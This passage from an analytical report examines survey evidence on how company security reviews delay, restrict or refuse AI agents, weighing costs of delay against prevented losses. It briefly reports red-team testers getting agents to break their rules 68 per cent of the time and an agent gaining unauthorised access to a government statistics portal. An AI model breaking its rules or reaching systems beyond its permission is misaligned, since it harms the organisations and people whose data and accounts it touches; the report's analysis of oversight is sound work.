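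The 62 per cent figure is better evidence than the 70 per cent that companies skip the limits reviewers ask for, because the 70 per cent would include a company that reviewed an agent thoroughly and capped its payments before letting it pay invoices on its own. The 62 per cent is still a loose measure, because "AI tools" may include chatbots and respondents decided for themselves which safeguards were right.

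Many of these companies would also struggle to check what their agents do. Although 84 per cent claimed to know how AI systems access their data and systems, only 49 per cent could see and audit every action an agent takes. When asked for their two main controls, a quarter chose explicitly defining what an agent may do, making it the least chosen option. Some of the others may well have permission limits but rank them third. Illumio, whose vice-president comments on the results in the article, sells containment products and so has a commercial interest in them.

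Other surveys also suggest that refusing approval until someone has defined the blast radius is far from universal. Deloitte found that about 80 per cent of organisations lacked mature governance for agents, such as clear boundaries between the decisions an agent may make alone and those that need a person. Security Point Break (2026) covers a January survey of 228 IT and security professionals, nearly three-quarters of whom said that agents often get more access than they need.

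### Many delays, and no good count of refusals

Security teams slow agents down. EMA's *The State of AI Friction* draws on an April 2026 survey of 152 IT and security leaders, which the data-security company Protegrity published. *Agentic AI Risk Survey* (Avner, 2026) covers 250 senior security leaders surveyed for Apono, which sells access controls. AvePoint's *The State of AI 2026* and a report by Salt Security (2026) also cover delays.

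| Survey | What respondents reported | Share |
|---|---|---|
| EMA | Security or compliance reviews had delayed AI projects before production | 82.9% |
| EMA | They had deployed AI in a reduced form, at least occasionally, over security concerns | 81.6% |
| Apono | Security and data concerns had slowed agent projects, added review steps or cut their scope | 98% |
| AvePoint | Data security and data management problems had delayed agents | 86% |
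| Salt Security | Worries about the connections between programs had delayed AI deployments | Almost half |

None of these figures counts outright refusals. They count organisations rather than projects, so a company that delayed one project out of 50 looks the same as one that delayed all 50. Every sponsor also sells something meant to remove the obstacle it asked about.

Apono's 98 per cent is the least informative figure. It combines the 77 per cent of respondents who reported moderate slowdowns or added scrutiny with the 21 per cent who reported significant delays or reduced scope, so one extra review could have put a company in the larger group. All the respondents also agreed that attacks on agents' work would do more damage than traditional cyberattacks. Security leaders are rarely unanimous, which suggests that the question's wording encouraged agreement.

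AvePoint found that organisations had delayed generative AI about as often as agents (86.9 and 86 per cent), by nearly six months on average in both cases. If reviewers were mainly worried about what an agent could do by itself, they would likely have delayed agents more often. Many of these delays probably came from disorganised data.

The reported length of a delay also depends on what the researchers count. Lagonsin (2026), in *Enterprise AI deployments slowed by security reviews*, reports that more than two-thirds of the delayed projects in EMA's survey stalled for at least a month, and nearly 30 per cent for four months or longer. NetFoundry's *The Real Reason for AI Deployment Delays* gives an average of eight days, but that covers only the network changes an AI deployment needs.

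Organisations in the Cequence survey had paused or abandoned 31 per cent of their pilots. This is the nearest thing to a count of cancelled agents, but it doesn't separate agents that reviewers refused from agents that didn't work. Gartner's widely quoted forecast is that companies will cancel more than 40 per cent of agent projects by the end of 2027. Jintellar's *Autonomy Is Not Access* lists Gartner's reasons as rising costs, unclear business value or inadequate risk controls, and only the last is a matter for security reviewers. In a survey covered by ASIS International's *5 Survey Takeaways About Agentic AI Risk Management*, 43 per cent gave a lack of risk and security controls as a reason not to adopt agents, but 38 per cent named complex integration and 28 per cent unclear business value.

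Companies could produce a much better count from their own approval records. For each request, they would need the decision, the reviewer's conditions and reasons, how many days the review took, and what the project team did next. Knowing what the team did next would let them distinguish a refusal that led the team to add a payment cap and reapply from one that ended the project.

Rushed launches and long delays can happen at the same company. If the survey of 1,100 people and EMA's survey both represented companies in general, at least 45 per cent of companies would have deployed some AI before its safeguards were in place and held up other AI for review. A security team might spend four months reviewing an agent that reads medical records while marketing launches another in an afternoon.

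### What reviewers' conditions change

Reviewers often approve an agent with less power than its team wanted. In EMA's survey, the reductions included limits on agents' autonomy and data access. Lagonsin reports that 69 per cent of the organisations ran agents that could write to databases or trigger actions in other software, but only 19.7 per cent had deployed highly autonomous systems.

Security teams also limit their own AI's autonomy. In a Darktrace survey of security professionals, 14 per cent said the teams that watch for attacks let AI act independently, 70 per cent said they let it act with a person's approval, and 13 per cent said they let it only recommend actions. In Strike48's *Agentic Security Survey* (2026), 84 of 100 security leaders agreed that agents should do the most basic alert sorting, but only 22 were ready to automate it fully.

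Companies also choose where agents work. Docker found that early use was concentrated in internal jobs, where teams get feedback quickly and can control the risks more easily. *Business leaders still don't trust AI agents, Harvard survey shows* (Kulp, 2025) reports that companies had not yet put agents in charge of core business functions. Models have improved a great deal in the year since that report.

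Anthropic is one of the few named companies whose conditions for approving agents are public. The ban on editing or deleting did little to limit its incident-response agent, because an engineer handled the repair.

A review can also find problems that a project team missed. Scale AI, which tests agents for companies before launch, first lists about 15 categories of harm, with examples of safe, bad and borderline behaviour. Its testers then try to provoke the bad behaviour. At one professional services firm, they got the agents to break their rules 68 per cent of the time, IT Brew reports. The report doesn't say whether the launch was approved, but a reviewer with that result would have good grounds to refuse any agent restrained only by its rules.

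A condition on approval can remove a little of the agent's value or most of it. Suppose the customer-case agent handles 300 replies a day, each of which would take an employee six minutes to write. If the agent sends replies by itself, it saves 30 hours of work a day. If it may only draft them, and an employee spends one minute checking each draft, it saves 25 hours. If each check takes four minutes, it saves 10 hours.

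A spending cap may not make an agent any less useful. The invoice agent pays about 30 invoices a day, so if they average £1,000, it would rarely get near its £50,000 limit. Restricting it to reading invoices would remove most of its value, because clerks would still have to make every payment. Starting with a small group of users delays the benefit for everyone else. EMA's 81.6 per cent could include all three kinds of restriction, so we can't tell from it how much companies lose.

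### The tools agents are given

Developers are adopting broader tools even as reviewers ask for narrower ones. Stein (2026), in *How are AI agents used?*, collected 177,436 publicly available tools created between November 2024 and February 2026 that use the Model Context Protocol, the main open standard for connecting agents to other software. Stein sorted them into perception tools, which read data; reasoning tools, which analyse it; and action tools, which make changes such as editing a file or sending an email.

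Stein estimated use from downloads, which were available for 42,498 of the tools. Action tools' share of use rose from 27 to 65 per cent in 16 months. Much of the increase came from general-purpose tools, such as those that let an agent control a web browser or a whole computer. An architect will find it almost impossible to list everything an agent can do with a tool that can click on anything.

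Most action tools support medium-stakes work, though tools for financial transactions are growing quickly. Stein rated the stakes using a US database that scores occupations from 0 to 100 on the impact of their decisions, with 50 to 75 counting as medium. These ratings reflect the kind of job a tool is for, while the danger also depends on where a company uses it. Editing files is rated medium-stakes, but an agent that edits the wrong file on a live system could stop every customer's orders.

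The study can't show that reviewers are approving more powerful agents. Stein didn't observe whether anyone used a tool after downloading it, and a hobbyist's download counts the same as a bank's. Software tools made up 90 per cent of downloads, so the trend mostly reflects what programmers want. The study does suggest that reviewers will have more to check, because by February 2026 developers were using AI to help build 62 per cent of new tool packages, up from 6 per cent in January 2025.

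### What waiting costs

Business leaders also hold AI back on their own initiative. Some 60 per cent admitted to having "intentionally slowed implementation" because of possible errors and malfunctions, according to Trout and colleagues, who cite Apotheker (2026), *CEOs are all in on AI but anxieties remain*, an article on an annual survey by Boston Consulting Group. WSJ's *Half of CEOs Say Their Jobs Depend on Getting AI Right* reports that the survey covered more than 2,300 executives in 16 countries. The 60 per cent figure doesn't indicate how long the delays lasted or whether they were justified.

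AIUC's estimate of the cost, about $200 billion of US output, is the largest published. It starts from an International Monetary Fund estimate that AI could raise US output by up to 5.4 per cent over ten years. AIUC assumes that a $30 trillion economy grows by 2 per cent a year to $36.57 trillion, then adds 5.4 per cent, or $1.97 trillion, as AI's contribution.

In the IMF's model, the gain rises with a country's score on an AI preparedness index, where the US scores 0.77. AIUC uses a score of 0.71 for a future with weaker institutions and 0.79 for one with stronger institutions. The difference in gain between the two futures is $1.97 trillion × 0.08 ÷ 0.77, or about $205 billion.

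AIUC chose those two scores itself, and the estimate would fall by half if the weaker future scored 0.75 instead of 0.71. The $205 billion is the gap in output in the tenth year, not the total over the decade, and is about half a per cent of the economy by then.

More importantly, the $200 billion is AIUC's estimate of the value of good insurance, which AIUC sells, and not of the cost of security teams refusing agents. CSIS's *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026) does argue that insurers' exclusions can also hold adoption back. The estimate also leaves out any harm that slower adoption would prevent. In the same report as the estimate, Trout and colleagues suggest that an AI disaster with about $100 billion of direct damage could cost the US several trillion dollars over five years if it set off an economic slowdown.

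A company can weigh the cost of delay against the loss it might prevent. Suppose the invoice agent would save £6,000 of clerks' time a month, but without a daily cap it could empty an account that holds £2 million. If the payments team needs a month to build a daily cap of £50,000, the delay costs £6,000. Waiting is worthwhile if the chance of losing the £2 million without the cap is more than about 0.3 per cent.

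If the reviewers spend another five months trying to list every other way the agent could make a wrong payment, the delay costs another £30,000 and the maximum payment loss is still £50,000. Those five months are probably a waste, although the first month's delay is well worth its cost.

The people who make this decision may not weigh both sides equally. Help Net Security's *Most companies count AI agents as insiders* (2026) reports that 69 per cent of the 600 chief information security officers surveyed by the security company Trellix worried about their own liability for incidents. Half the chief executives in Boston Consulting Group's survey thought their jobs depended on getting results from AI. A security chief gains little personally from approving a useful agent and could be blamed if it fails, while a chief executive may feel pressure to launch too early.

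Raghu Nandakumara of Illumio would make the business leader who approved the agent's use responsible for the outcome, and the security chief responsible for the agent's limits and for how quickly someone can stop it. This division is sensible because the business leader then answers for the losses as well as the savings. Nandakumara adds that an agent shouldn't be in production if nobody can name its owner.

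### Agents that nobody approved

Clinton and Lee argue that refusal leads to shadow adoption. They are probably right that some staff will use AI without approval, but the surveys don't show how many. In NetFoundry's survey of 200 security and technology chiefs, 90 per cent were moderately or very concerned about staff adopting AI without approval, but this measures concern rather than use. In the Trellix survey, 63 per cent said they couldn't see well enough how employees used AI tools. Okta found that fewer than half of security chiefs could confidently say where their agents were, what the agents could access or what they were authorised to do.

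Security chiefs may not know about agents that other departments have approved, so employees are a better source on how many agents are unapproved. Okta's *AI Agents at Work 2026* draws on a survey of 492 knowledge workers and 292 executives. But all the workers had used AI in the previous three months, so the survey can't show how common unapproved agents are among staff in general. To learn whether withholding approval leads to more unapproved agents, researchers would also need to compare companies that refuse most requests with companies that approve most of them.

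Whether refusal reduces harm could depend on the missing number, which is how many refused teams use agents anyway. Suppose 100 teams each want an agent. If the company approves them all with caps, each has a 2 per cent chance of an incident that costs £20,000, for an expected loss of £40,000. If it refuses them all, some teams use agents through personal accounts with no cap, each with a 5 per cent chance of an incident that costs £200,000. Refusal then lowers the expected loss to £30,000 if three teams do this, but raises it to £100,000 if ten do.

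A company that withholds approval can influence how many staff use unapproved agents. It could block those agents technically or quickly offer staff a limited agent. A clerk with an approved agent that drafts payments has less reason to paste invoices into a personal AI account.

### Whether withholding approval reduces incidents

Surveys of incidents can't settle this either, because their categories are too broad. Trellix found that 95 per cent of companies had linked an AI agent or other autonomous system to an insider incident of some kind in the past year, however minor or serious. In June, an agent researching public spending on medicines got unauthorised access to an Australian government statistics portal, apparently without reaching anyone's medical records. That would count the same as a leak of a million patient files. In the survey of 1,100 decision-makers, three in four organisations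 had run into an AI-related security issue or warning sign, which is a different but equally broad category.

Comparing the answers from companies with and without strict approval wouldn't be enough, because companies that review less may also notice fewer incidents. Suppose one company reviews every agent and logs every action. It has 50 agents and 10 incidents in a year, and notices them all. Another reviews nothing and has 200 agents and 80 incidents, but notices only one in ten. The second company would report eight incidents, fewer than the first, although its agents fail twice as often. Such undercounting is a serious problem when only 49 per cent of organisations can audit every action.

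Cause and effect could also run the other way. A company that has just lost a database may introduce strict reviews, so a survey would find strict reviews at companies with bad records.

Incident counts should be adjusted for use. AIUC combined public data on AI failures and found that incidents roughly doubled each year from 2023 to 2025, while use grew about 350 per cent a year. Over two years, incidents roughly quadrupled, but incidents per unit of use fell by about 80 per cent. Trout and colleagues treat this result cautiously because it rests on three annual figures, mixes near misses with real harm and relies mostly on consumer use. They also think the worst incidents are getting more severe. IT Brew cites a CrowdStrike finding that risky behaviour by agents is growing 2.5 times as fast as risky behaviour by people, but without knowing how fast the number of agents is growing, we can't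 tell whether each agent is becoming riskier.

For a fair test, a large company could take requests for similar low-risk agents and require a randomly chosen half of the teams to state and enforce a maximum loss before launch. The other half would launch after a basic security check. Both groups would need the same logging, so that the company noticed incidents equally well, and a backstop cap to keep any loss tolerable. After a year, the company would compare money lost, records exposed, work completed and days of delay.

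Serious incidents are rare, so the test would have to be large. If 4 per cent of agents had one after the basic check and 2 per cent after the stricter review, researchers would need about 1,140 agents in each group for an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference. Few companies have that many similar agents, but an insurer or regulator could combine results from several companies. Near misses are more common. If their rates were 40 and 20 per cent, about 80 agents in each group would be enough, though a fall in near misses wouldn't prove that the largest losses had become less likely.

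Where random assignment isn't practical, researchers could compare agents just above and just below a company's own review threshold. If only agents that can spend more than £10,000 a day need a full review, agents with limits close to £10,000 should otherwise be similar. Teams may ask for £9,999 to avoid the review, so the researchers would have to check for a cluster of requests just under the threshold.

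Either study would have to include the teams whose agents never launched. Some of those teams will have gone back to doing the work by hand, and others will have started using an unapproved agent. If researchers left out losses from unapproved agents, a review that drove staff to use agents through personal accounts would look like a success.
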